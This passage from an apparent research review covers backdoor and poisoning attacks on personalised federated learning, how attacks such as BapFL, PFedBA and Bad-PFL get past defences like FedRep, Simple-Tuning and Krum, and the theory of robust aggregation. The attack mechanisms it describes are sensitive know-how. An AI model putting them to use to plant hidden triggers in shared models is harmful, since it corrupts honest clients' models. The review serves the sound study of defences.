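| ResNet-18, BadNet | 89.2 | 90.1 | 39.3 |
| Small network, Blended | 76.7 | 77.1 | 13.8 |
| Small network, BadNet | 76.5 | 71.0 | 6.4 |

Retraining alone does almost nothing, so the reset is what breaks the link. Simple-Tuning also raised accuracy on clean images, from 78.1% to 81.1% in the first row. But on ResNet-18 the attacks still succeeded at least two fifths of the time, possibly because clean images share some features with the trigger, so a new classifier relearns part of the link.

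Ditto fails for a related reason. Suppose a client's loss has steepness $h$ in some parameter. If an attacker shifts the global value of that parameter, the fraction of the shift that reaches the personal model is

$$\frac{\lambda}{h+\lambda}.$$

With $h=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, this is the 9% from the earlier example of ordinary poisoning. But a parameter that matters only when the trigger is present has $h=0$ on clean data, so the whole shift eventually reaches the personal model for any positive $\lambda$. A smaller $\lambda$ only slows the shift. With Qin and colleagues' settings, a client trains its personal model for about 3,200 steps, which at $\lambda=0.01$ is enough to close about 96% of a fixed gap.

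Lowering the penalty weight $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the attack's success rate only slightly and made training much slower. In *Bad-PFL*, Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed the penalty altogether from full-sharing methods, and the success rate on personal models dropped to about 10%. But without the penalty, the personal models also lost what it lets them learn from other clients.

### When clients' differences are the shield

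FedBN shares the classifier, so its protection must come from somewhere else. A batch-normalisation layer turns each signal $x$ into

$$\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the signal's usual mean and spread, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Qin and colleagues reason that clients with different data end up with different layers of this kind, so a trigger that activates certain units in the attacker's network may not activate them in another client's.

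They tested this by distributing the CIFAR-10 images at random, so that all clients had similar data. FedBN's protection disappeared on ResNet-18, because it had come from the differences between clients' data. Keeping only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ private protected clients even better than FedBN, whereas keeping only $\mu$ and $\sigma$ private let the Blended attack succeed about 90% of the time on ResNet-18.

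Partial sharing overall still helped when clients' data were similar. This makes sense for FedRep, because a private classifier can treat clean images as the attacker's does and still resist the backdoor, as long as it has never been trained on the trigger. With FedBN, a hostile client is probably most dangerous to clients whose data resemble its own. In this case heterogeneity is a source of robustness, although Li and colleagues blamed it in the Ditto paper for the conflict between fairness and robustness.

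### Attacks designed for personalised models

Qin and colleagues ended by asking whether someone could design an attack that gets past FedRep and Simple-Tuning. Ye, Chen and colleagues soon did so in *BapFL* (2023). They attacked FedPer, a close relative of FedRep in which clients train the shared layers and the private classifier together, and succeeded 94% of the time on MNIST (handwritten digits), 81% on Fashion MNIST and 59% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the best older attack reached 37%, and Simple-Tuning lowered BapFL's rate only to 89%.

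BapFL works through the shared layers, making the trigger's features resemble those of the class the attacker wants. Every honest client trains its own classifier to recognise that class, so the attack doesn't need the victims' classifiers to have learned anything unusual. In the calculation above, this means the trigger's features no longer lie in a direction that clean data leave unchanged.

Differences between clients still reduced the damage. On CIFAR-10, BapFL's success rate was 68% when clients had similar mixtures of classes and 18% when the mixtures were very different. Sharing fewer layers also gave some protection. When clients shared six layers of the CIFAR-10 network instead of seven, the older attacks' success fell by more than 40% and accuracy fell by about 1%, but BapFL still reached 59%. The test favoured the attackers, since two of the five clients in every round were hostile.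 When they attacked only every sixteenth round, BapFL was much less effective unless they also scaled up their updates.

Lyu and colleagues then presented PFedBA, an attack that makes the hidden task resemble the ordinary one, so that honest training does little to erase it. It succeeded more than 80% of the time against ten personalisation methods on four datasets. Against four server-side defences on Fashion MNIST, it succeeded at least 73.8% of the time, while no older attack exceeded 58%. Fan and colleagues object that PFedBA's trigger is a fixed pattern, which makes it easier to detect. Their attack, Bad-PFL, uses features that occur naturally in the data and that any model will learn when it learns the attacker's chosen class.

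The table compares success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent. A range covers all the older attacks that the study tried.

| Study and attack | Hostile clients | Ditto | FedBN | FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, Blended | 1 of 100 | 95.6 | under 20 | under 20 |
| Fan and colleagues, six older attacks | 10% | 69–79 | 28–59 | 13–28 |
| Lyu and colleagues, five older attacks | 10% | 54–72 | 44–62 | 11–74 |
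| Lyu and colleagues, PFedBA | 10% | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.4 |
| Fan and colleagues, Bad-PFL | 10% | 94.1 | 82.2 | 98.0 |

FedRep did not protect against either of the new attacks. Bad-PFL also reached a 94% success rate with one hostile client in a hundred. Fine-tuning barely affected it, with a success rate of 97% on FedRep after 45 steps, and combining updates by their median lowered the rate on FedRep only to 77%.

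The results for older attacks disagree. In Fan and colleagues' tests, they mostly failed against FedRep, as Qin and colleagues would expect, but in Lyu and colleagues' tests, four of the five succeeded more than half of the time. Neurotoxin, which both studies tested, succeeded 28% of the time in one and 56% in the other. The test conditions must have differed, because FedRep's accuracy on clean images was about 80% in the first study and 92% in the second. On CIFAR-100, the same four attacks succeeded against FedRep about 80% to 88% of the time in Lyu and colleagues' tests. Partial sharing may therefore protect much less than Qin and colleagues' results suggest, even against attacks that weren't designed to defeat it.

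The evidence on FedBN is also mixed. Ye and colleagues found that it gave negligible protection against a simple attack. In Lyu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, FedBN's figures are identical to plain fine-tuning's for four of the six attacks. That would happen if the network had no batch-normalisation layers to keep private, so these figures may be weak evidence about FedBN.

All of these rates are averages over clients. A rate of 20% could mean that the trigger works one time in five on every client's model, or that it always works on a fifth of the models, in which case those clients have no protection.

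Other forms of personalisation have their own weaknesses. In some systems, a server-side network called a hypernetwork generates each client's model. *How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?*, a 2023 workshop paper, shows that an attacker can use the hypernetwork to pass a backdoor to all the honest clients' models. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) studies clients that adapt their models to new data while using them. It reports a poisoning attack that does lasting damage to many honest clients and is hard for basic defences to detect.

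### Filtering what the client learns

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BDPFL*, designed a defence for this setting. Each client trains two models, one that it shares and one that it keeps. The two learn from each other's predictions and from heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected a decision. A backdoored model's heatmap may highlight the trigger, while a clean one highlights the object. Backdoors travel mostly through the deeper layers, Zhu and colleagues argue, so what the private model learns from layer $l$ of the shared one gets the weight

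$$\beta_l=\frac{1}{1+\gamma l}.$$

Here $\gamma$ controls how fast the weight declines. With $\gamma=1$, the first layer has a weight of one half and the fourth has one fifth.

On CIFAR-10, BDPFL cut BapFL's success rate from 63.9% to 1.3% and PFedBA's from 100% to 6.2%, with no loss of accuracy. It cut an older attack's rate from 81.6% to 2.5%. Without the heatmaps, the rate was 14.7% and accuracy was almost ten points lower. These results are strong, particularly since three of the ten clients in every round were hostile.

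The main comparisons don't include Bad-PFL, which would be a harder test. Its trigger is made of features that an honest model also uses, so a clean heatmap might highlight them too. Like BDPFL, *PFL-ALP* purifies the model on the client, and it also has the server cluster the clients.

### Attacks on one group

Overall accuracy can also hide an attack like Meerza and Liu's *EAB-FL* (2024), which makes a model perform worse for one demographic group. If that group is a tenth of the population, a 20-point drop in its accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only two points.

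Unlike a backdoor, this attack affects inputs that honest clients may have in their own data, so personalisation has something to work with. Suppose a parameter affects predictions only for the targeted group, which makes up a share $p$ of a client's data. The steepness of the client's average loss in that parameter is then proportional to $p$. Setting $h=p$ in the formula for Ditto, with $\lambda=0.1$, gives the share of the attacker's shift that reaches the client's model:

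| Group's share of the client's data | Share of the shift that gets through |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |
| None | 100% |

Personalisation would therefore protect the group well at clients with many of its members, but hardly at all at clients with few. Clients with few members are also the least able to notice the attack. Resetting the classifier, as in Simple-Tuning, might not help them, because they would have few examples to relearn how to treat the group from. The prediction that protection depends on the group's size at each client comes from a simple model. It could be tested by running the attack in a federation that uses Ditto or FedRep and measuring the fairness gap at each client.

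### Altered inputs passed between clients

Planting a backdoor requires taking part in training, often many times. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that poisoning attacks often fall short in realistic federations because they assume that many clients are hostile or that the server selects the hostile ones often. An attacker who instead alters inputs to a model already in use needs only a similar model, and in ordinary federated learning every client receives an exact copy.

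*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a shared spam filter. A hostile client can use its own copy to find a message that gets past everyone else's. If the clients' filters differ, some may catch the message.

For a linear model the effect is easy to calculate. Let the attacker's model score an input as $u\cdot x$ and the victim's as $v\cdot x$. The attacker moves the input a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers its own score fastest. The victim's score then falls by

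$$\varepsilon\,\|v\|\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $u$ and $v$. If the models are identical, the attack has its full effect. At 60 degrees it has half, and at 90 degrees none.

Kim and colleagues compared federated averaging, local-only training and FedEM among 40 clients. The table gives accuracy in per cent. An outsider is an attacker who took no part in the federation and trained a separate substitute model.

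| Data and method | Ordinary inputs | Altered by another client | Altered by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, federated averaging | 93 | 0 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, local-only | 38 | 33 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10, FedEM | 76 | 13 | 21 |
| CelebA, federated averaging | 78 | 0 | 13 |
| CelebA, local-only | 61 | 37 | 34 |
| CelebA, FedEM | 81 | 13 | 26 |
| Fake News, federated averaging | 61 | 0 | 25 |
| Fake News, local-only | 79 | 23 | 48 |
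| Fake News, FedEM | 76 | 26 | 48 |

With a single shared model, another client's attack always worked. Personalised models resisted some attacks, and the more the clients' models differed, the less often an attack carried over. But accuracy on inputs altered by another client was still only 13% on CIFAR-10, barely better than guessing among ten classes, and 26% on Fake News, worse than guessing between two. Protection also varied widely between clients on CelebA, where FedEM's accuracy on such inputs had a mean of 13% and a standard deviation of 20 points.

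Personalisation alone is therefore a weak defence. Kim and colleagues' method, pFedDef, combines it with adversarial training, in which clients also train on altered inputs with the correct labels. Kim and colleagues report that pFedDef is at least 60% more robust to other clients' attacks than adversarial training of a single shared model. This gain is relative, so if the shared model withstood 20% of the attacks, pFedDef would withstand at least 32%.

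Varied data also help protect a single shared model from outside attackers. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) finds that spreading different data over many clients and averaging their models both make it harder to transfer an attack from a separately trained model. But an attacker with data from only a few users could still train a model good enough for such an attack. Xiong and colleagues propose adversarial training as a defence here too, because robustness, like attacks, can transfer between models.

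In *Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning*, Fan and Chen (2026) find that personalised methods are more vulnerable to attacks of this kind than centralised learning. They seem to disagree with Kim and colleagues because the two studies use different baselines. Personalised models are harder to attack than Kim and colleagues' baseline, a shared model that every attacker already holds. In centralised learning, users needn't receive the model at all, whereas a hostile client in a personalised federation still has a model that shares much of its training with the victim's. Fan and Chen's defence adds random noise to inputs and changes how the models train, so that an attack made on one client's model is less likely to work on another's.

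## How much should clients share when some are hostile?

Poisoned updates and backdoors reach an honest client through whatever it shares with the others. A client that shared nothing would be safe from both, but it would also learn nothing from anyone else. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, work out how much an honest client should share when it doesn't know who is hostile. Client $i$ chooses its parameters $\theta_i$ to minimise

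$$(1-c)\,F_i(\theta_i)+c\,F_{\text{honest}}(\theta_i),$$

where $F_i$ is the loss on its own data and $F_{\text{honest}}$ is the average loss of all honest clients. The collaboration level $c$ runs from 0, which is local-only training, to 1, which is full collaboration. When the model is a single mean, $c$ plays the part of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ in Ditto, but attackers here may send anything, whereas Ditto's formula assumes that they scatter around the honest average.

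The client can't compute $F_{\text{honest}}$ because it doesn't know which clients are honest. Instead, at every step it sends its current model to all the others and asks for their gradients, which show how each would change the model to lower its own loss. It combines these gradients with a robust rule, then updates its model using a weighted average of its own gradient (weight $1-c$) and the combined one (weight $c$). Every client does this for its own model, so 20 clients need 380 model transfers per step. Allouah and colleagues offer the algorithm as a way to analyse the problem, not as an efficient method.

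### What a robust rule can promise

Suppose that $f$ of the $n$ clients are hostile and that the clients send $v_1,\dots,v_n$. A rule $R$ has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if, whichever $n-f$ clients are the honest ones,

$$\|R(v_1,\dots,v_n)-\bar v\|^2\le\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|v_i-\bar v\|^2,$$

where $\bar v$ is the honest average. The sum divided by $n-f$ is the variance of the honest updates. With $\kappa=0.25$, attackers can push the result at most half a standard deviation away from the honest average.

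No rule can reduce $\kappa$ to zero if there may be attackers. Suppose 500 of 600 clients send 0, the other 100 send 1, and up to 100 are hostile. If the clients sending 1 are the attackers, all honest updates are 0 and the rule has to return 0. But the attackers could equally be 100 of the clients sending 0. The honest average is then 0.2 and the honest variance 0.16, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.04, a quarter of the variance, and $\kappa$ must be at least 0.25. With up to $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, the general lower bound is $f/(n-2f)$, which rises steeply as the attackers approach half of the clients. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) also cites this bound.

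### Estimating a mean among attackers

Allouah and colleagues begin with clients that each want to estimate a mean from $m$ data points with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Write $s=\sigma^2/m$ for the squared error of a client working alone, $D$ for the distance between its true mean and the honest average, and $\Delta^2$ for the variance of the honest clients' true means. When there are many honest clients, their bound on the client's expected squared error is close to three times

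$$\underbrace{(1-c)^2s}_{\text{local noise}}+\underbrace{c^2D^2}_{\text{distance from others}}+\underbrace{\kappa c^2(s+\Delta^2)}_{\text{damage by attackers}}.$$

Sharing more reduces the client's own noise, but it pulls the estimate towards other people's means and gives the attackers more influence. The factor $s+\Delta^2$ is the variance of what honest clients send, since their averages differ both by luck and because their true means differ. The bound is lowest at

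$$c^*=\frac{s}{s+D^2+\kappa(s+\Delta^2)}.$$

At the best collaboration level, $c^*$, the bound is $s(1-c^*)$, compared with $s$ for a client that works alone. Collaboration therefore lowers the bound by a fraction $c^*$.

The main simulation had 600 clients with 20 points each, $\sigma=15$, and true client means with a standard deviation of 2, so $s=11.25$ and $\Delta^2=4$. The table gives $c^*$ for clients at different distances from the honest average, with $\kappa$ at its lowest possible value.

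| Client's distance from the average | No attackers | 100 attackers | 150 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| One standard deviation | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Two | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Three | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The row for one standard deviation also gives the best collaboration level when all clients must use the same one, as they did in the simulation. The attackers reversed the sign of their updates. The defence first applied nearest-neighbour mixing, a step from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) that replaces each update with an average of those closest to it, and then took a trimmed mean. With 150 attackers, the best common level cut the average error by 50% compared with working alone, close to the 49% the formula implies. Full collaboration would have been a poor choice, because its bound is slightly higher than the bound for working alone.

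Noisier data favour more sharing, up to a limit. With 100 attackers, the formula gives a sharing level of 0.01 when $\sigma$ is 1 and 0.74 when $\sigma$ is 31, the noisiest case in the simulations. The level cannot exceed $1/(1+\kappa)$, here 0.8, because noise in the honest updates also lets the attackers do more damage. In Allouah and colleagues' simulations, the best level also stayed below 1, however noisy the data were.

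Clients with unusual data gain least from pooling, though this is an inference from the formula and not a result in the paper. With 100 attackers, collaborating at the best level lowers the bound by 75% for a client at the average and by 22% for one three standard deviations away. A common level for all clients can leave the unusual client worse off than training alone, as can a single penalty weight in Ditto. At a common level of 0.59, its bound would be 40% higher than with no sharing. Robustness and performance uniformity therefore conflict again, in the sense that the levels that best protect honest clients give them unequal errors, while local-only training does not.

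This inequality is larger without attackers, though. Leaving out the common factor of three, the gap in the bound between those two clients is 8.6 without attackers and 5.9 with 100 of them. The gap shrinks because attackers mostly reduce the benefit to typical clients, who had more of it to begin with.

### When a client should train alone

The second half of the analysis covers binary classification. Allouah and colleagues assume smooth, strongly convex losses and bound how much worse client $i$'s model is than the best model for its population. After enough training steps, and with many honest clients, their Theorem 1 comes to roughly

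$$\frac{5L\kappa G^2}{\mu^2}c^2+2\Phi c+\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt m}(1-c).$$

The first term is the attackers' damage, where $G^2$ bounds the variance of the honest clients' gradients, and $L$ and $\mu$ describe how sharply the losses curve. In the middle term, $\Phi$ is the most that any model's expected loss could differ between the client's own population and the honest clients' combined population. The last term is the cost of having only $m$ examples, and $\beta$ grows with the flexibility of the model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best level is

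$$c^*\approx\frac{\sqrt{P/m}-\Phi}{(f/n)\,G^2},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where $P$ is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the model can fit.

If $\Phi$ is larger than $\sqrt{P/m}$, the client should train alone. With $P=100$ and $\Phi=0.2$, for example, this happens once the client has more than 2,500 examples, though this number only illustrates the direction because the constants are missing. Neither the number of attackers nor $G$ affects the threshold, because the attackers' damage grows with $c^2$ while the other two terms change in proportion to $c$, which makes the damage negligible when a client shares very little. In this analysis, attackers affect only how much a client should share if it shares at all.

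However, the threshold partly reflects the method of proof. When estimating a mean, any client, however unusual, gains by sharing a little, because the error from its distance to the others also scales with $c^2$. The classification bound covers much less favourable cases. Beyond the threshold, it no longer guarantees that sharing helps, but this doesn't prove that sharing does harm.

### Phishing and handwritten digits

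Allouah and colleagues tested these predictions with 20 clients on a phishing-detection dataset and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They used logistic regression for phishing detection and a small neural network for MNIST, with the same attack and defence as in the simulation. They tested each client's model on that client's own mixture of classes.

With nine hostile clients, full collaboration failed completely despite the robust rule. Accuracy fell below 50%, which on a two-class task such as phishing is worse than tossing a coin. The limit on $\kappa$ makes this unsurprising:

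| Hostile clients out of 20 | Lowest possible $\kappa$ | Highest useful $c$ for a mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 0.18 |

With nine attackers, even the best rule may return a result more than two standard deviations from the honest average. Lowering the collaboration level recovered much of the lost accuracy. On MNIST, with little data per client and three or six attackers, an intermediate level beat both local-only training and full collaboration. The same was true on the phishing data with three attackers. When clients had more examples of the phishing data, local-only training overtook full collaboration with fewer attackers.

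In these tests the researchers identified the best level after seeing how each one performed. A real client would have to choose in advance, without knowing $f$, $\Phi$ or $G$. *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (2026) shows one practical way to do this, in which each client holds back a fifth of its data and uses it to choose a mixture of fully trained local and federated models. That paper includes no attackers, and validation on clean data would miss a backdoor. Holding back data also hurts clients with few examples the most, and they have the most reason to collaborate.

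### Why differences between honest clients help attackers

In both bounds, the attackers' term is $\kappa$ times a measure of how much honest updates vary. When honest clients differ more, an attacker's update can deviate further without standing out. *ProDiGy* (2025) describes these differences as a similarity gap among honest gradients that attackers exploit.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) proves a lower limit on the error that holds however many gradients the clients compute, so longer training can't get below it. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs two problems that have different solutions but for which a robust rule returns the same result. Any method that relies on the rule must be wrong on at least one of them, which gives a similar limit.

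Differences between clients can also lower the number of attackers that a federation can survive. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, let the variance of honest gradients grow as the model moves away from its optimum:

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F_{\text{honest}}(w)\|^2\le G^2+B^2\|\nabla F_{\text{honest}}(w)\|^2.$$

Here $G$ reflects how far apart the clients' best models are, and $B$ how much the steepness of their losses differs. For strongly convex losses, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee a useful model unless

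$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2},$$

and that below this point the guaranteed error is still at least proportional to $\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$. If $B=0$, the federation can tolerate attackers up to half of the clients, but if $B^2=1$ it can tolerate only a third. With six attackers among 20 clients, raising $B^2$ from 0 to 1 quadruples the minimum error.

Ruan and colleagues show that random variation from training on small batches gives attackers more room, and that clients can remove this variation by sending a running average of their recent gradients. The variation due to $G$ remains. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, find that in linear regression $B^2$ shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of new examples per client in each round. With enough data, training can therefore again tolerate attackers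 making up nearly half of the clients, at least when all honest clients' inputs have the same covariance. But their error bound also includes a term, equal to $\kappa$ times the average squared distance between honest clients' true models, that more data and more rounds don't change.

### Keeping the differences local

If differences in what clients send give attackers room, clients can try to keep those differences out of what they send. Suppose a parameter's best value is 1 for half of the honest clients and $-1$ for the other half. At the best shared value, 0, their gradients are $-1$ and 1, with a variance of 1, so with $\kappa=0.25$, attackers can push the combined gradient off by up to 0.5. Suppose instead that the clients share a feature and each keeps its 1 or $-1$ in a private head. When the shared feature is right, all its honest gradients are zero, so the robust rule must return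 zero whatever the attackers send.

Mishchenko, Gorbunov and colleagues formalised this argument in *Partially Personalized Federated Learning* (2023). They assume that one set of shared parameters allows every honest client to fit its data perfectly once it has trained its private part, and prove that training can then withstand Byzantine clients even though the clients' data differ. Such a split always exists, because clients could keep every parameter private, but then they wouldn't be collaborating. The paper leaves finding a useful split to future work. Allouah and colleagues object that the robustness comes mostly from the assumption, since attackers have little to exploit if the honest clients already agree on a solution. They also note that the analysis covers convergence but not how well the models do on new data.

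Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, address part of this objection by allowing noisy labels and a limited number of examples. Their method is much like FedRep, but each client uses separate batches of data for its linear head and for the shared layers. Each client sends the server a running average of its gradients for the shared layers, and the server uses a robust rule to combine these averages.

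After $T$ rounds with $\tau$ examples per batch, the average squared gradient of the shared layers is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Delta_0}{\sqrt T}+\kappa\sigma^2\left(\frac{d_{\text{rep}}}{\tau H}+\frac{d_{\text{head}}}{\tau}\right)+\Big(\kappa+\kappa^2+\frac{1+\kappa}{H}\Big)\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sqrt T},$$

leaving out logarithms. Here $H$ is the number of honest clients, $\Delta_0$ depends on the starting point, $\sigma^2$ is the label noise, $\sigma_g^2$ is the noise in the gradients, and the two $d$'s measure the size of the parts to be learned. Every term shrinks with more rounds or more data. The term in the regression paper that multiplies $\kappa$ by the differences between clients' models is gone. This is the closest formal support for the conjecture of Ding and colleagues that personalised training makes the shared model more robust.

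The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. One representation must suit every honest client, so that these clients differ only in their heads and noise. Training must start and stay close to that representation, and each client must fit its head exactly. The guarantee also requires $\kappa$ to be below a fixed cap, which limits the share of attackers. Toso and colleagues don't know whether this cap is necessary, since enough data removes the need for a similar cap in regression.

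The theorem is also weak because $d_{\text{head}}$, despite its name, is at least as large as the number of shared parameters, and adding honest clients doesn't reduce the term containing it. With a million shared parameters and $\kappa=0.1$, each client would need about 100,000 new examples per round just to bring that term down to the size of the label noise. For most neural networks, then, the theorem explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee useful accuracy.

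The experiments compare the method with a single shared model trained with the same robust rules. Each round on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST had 50 honest clients and five attackers, who either shifted their updates slightly or copied an honest client. When the attackers copied and the robust rule was a version of Krum, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.5% with private heads and 46.4% without them. On FEMNIST, it was 92.4% with them and 70.3% without. But each CIFAR-10 client had pictures from only two classes, so much of the 42-point gap would probably appear without any attack, as in Jiang and Lin's comparison of fine-tuned and global models.

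Two other results isolate the effect of the attackers better. On FEMNIST, Toso and colleagues kept five copying attackers and reduced the number of honest clients per round. The shared model's accuracy fell sharply, but accuracy with private heads stayed near 90% even with ten honest clients, when a third of the participants were hostile. The same team also predicted exam scores at 139 schools, with 20 honest clients and five attackers per round. The shared model's error ranged from 0.65 to 0.77 depending on the attack and the rule. Private heads lowered it only modestly, to about 0.63, but the error then hardly varied with the attack or the rule.

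Only the shared layers become more robust here, and keeping the heads private doesn't remove the need for the robust rule. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how long simulated jet engines would last, using four clients whose engines had different faults. Sharing a feature extractor and keeping the heads local closed about 70% of the accuracy gap between local-only and centralised training. But it gave no protection against a backdoor that hid impending failures, because the attack worked through the shared extractor.

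When the server also used Krum to choose among the extractors, the backdoor's success rate was 2.8%, compared with 94.9% under ordinary averaging, and accuracy fell slightly. Krum was also the only rule in the study that withstood two colluding clients out of four. No rule can guarantee this when half the clients are hostile, so the result depends on the attack. Mitra and colleagues expect that an attacker who targets particular layers would get past Krum.

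### Choosing partners instead of a level

A single collaboration level treats everyone else as one group. A client with unusual data may have a few useful partners among many useless or hostile ones, and a low $c$ reduces the influence of all of them equally. In *Beyond Parameter Space* (2026), Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay let each client choose its partners by how similarly their models behave on its own data. Their method, LIGHTYEAR, has no server. Clients send their models directly to one another, and client $i$ gives client $j$ the agreement score

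$$A_{ij}=\frac{\langle K_i,K_j\rangle}{\|K_i\|\,\|K_j\|}.$$

Each $K$ is a table, adjusted to remove its averages, with a row and a column for every example in client $i$'s validation data. Each entry measures how strongly a small change to the model's last layer that affects one example also affects another. Two models that relate the examples to one another in the same way score 1. The client takes an equally weighted average of the models that score at least 0.6, then moves its own model towards that average by a fraction that shrinks each round.

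Konstantin and colleagues tested LIGHTYEAR on five datasets, four of them medical, with five to eight clients. Faulty clients added noise to their models, reversed the signs of their parameters or sent random ones. LIGHTYEAR remained stable as the number of faulty clients rose to all but one, while the other methods, including Ditto and Krum, had severe problems once more than half were faulty. Each client in LIGHTYEAR judges the others against its own model and data, so this result doesn't contradict the limit of one half, which applies when a method has only the honest majority to rely on.

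The faults were crude, however, and a deliberate attacker could exploit a gap in the score. If the last layer is linear and the client compares raw outputs, $K$ depends only on the features entering that layer, so an attacker could corrupt only the last layer and still score 1. A backdoored model might also pass. LIGHTYEAR has no theorem comparable to those for robust rules, and its pairwise exchanges require many model transfers in large federations, with 56 per round for eight clients and 9,900 for a hundred.

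Selection can also leave unusual clients with too few partners. Clients differed most on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals with different scanners, and honest models scored lowest there. Konstantin and colleagues acknowledge that a low-scoring model can still be useful, so they set the threshold cautiously. *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) lets clients reconsider their partners as their gradients change, instead of applying a fixed standard of similarity, and proves that training converges. It mentions robustness to hostile clients only as a likely further benefit.
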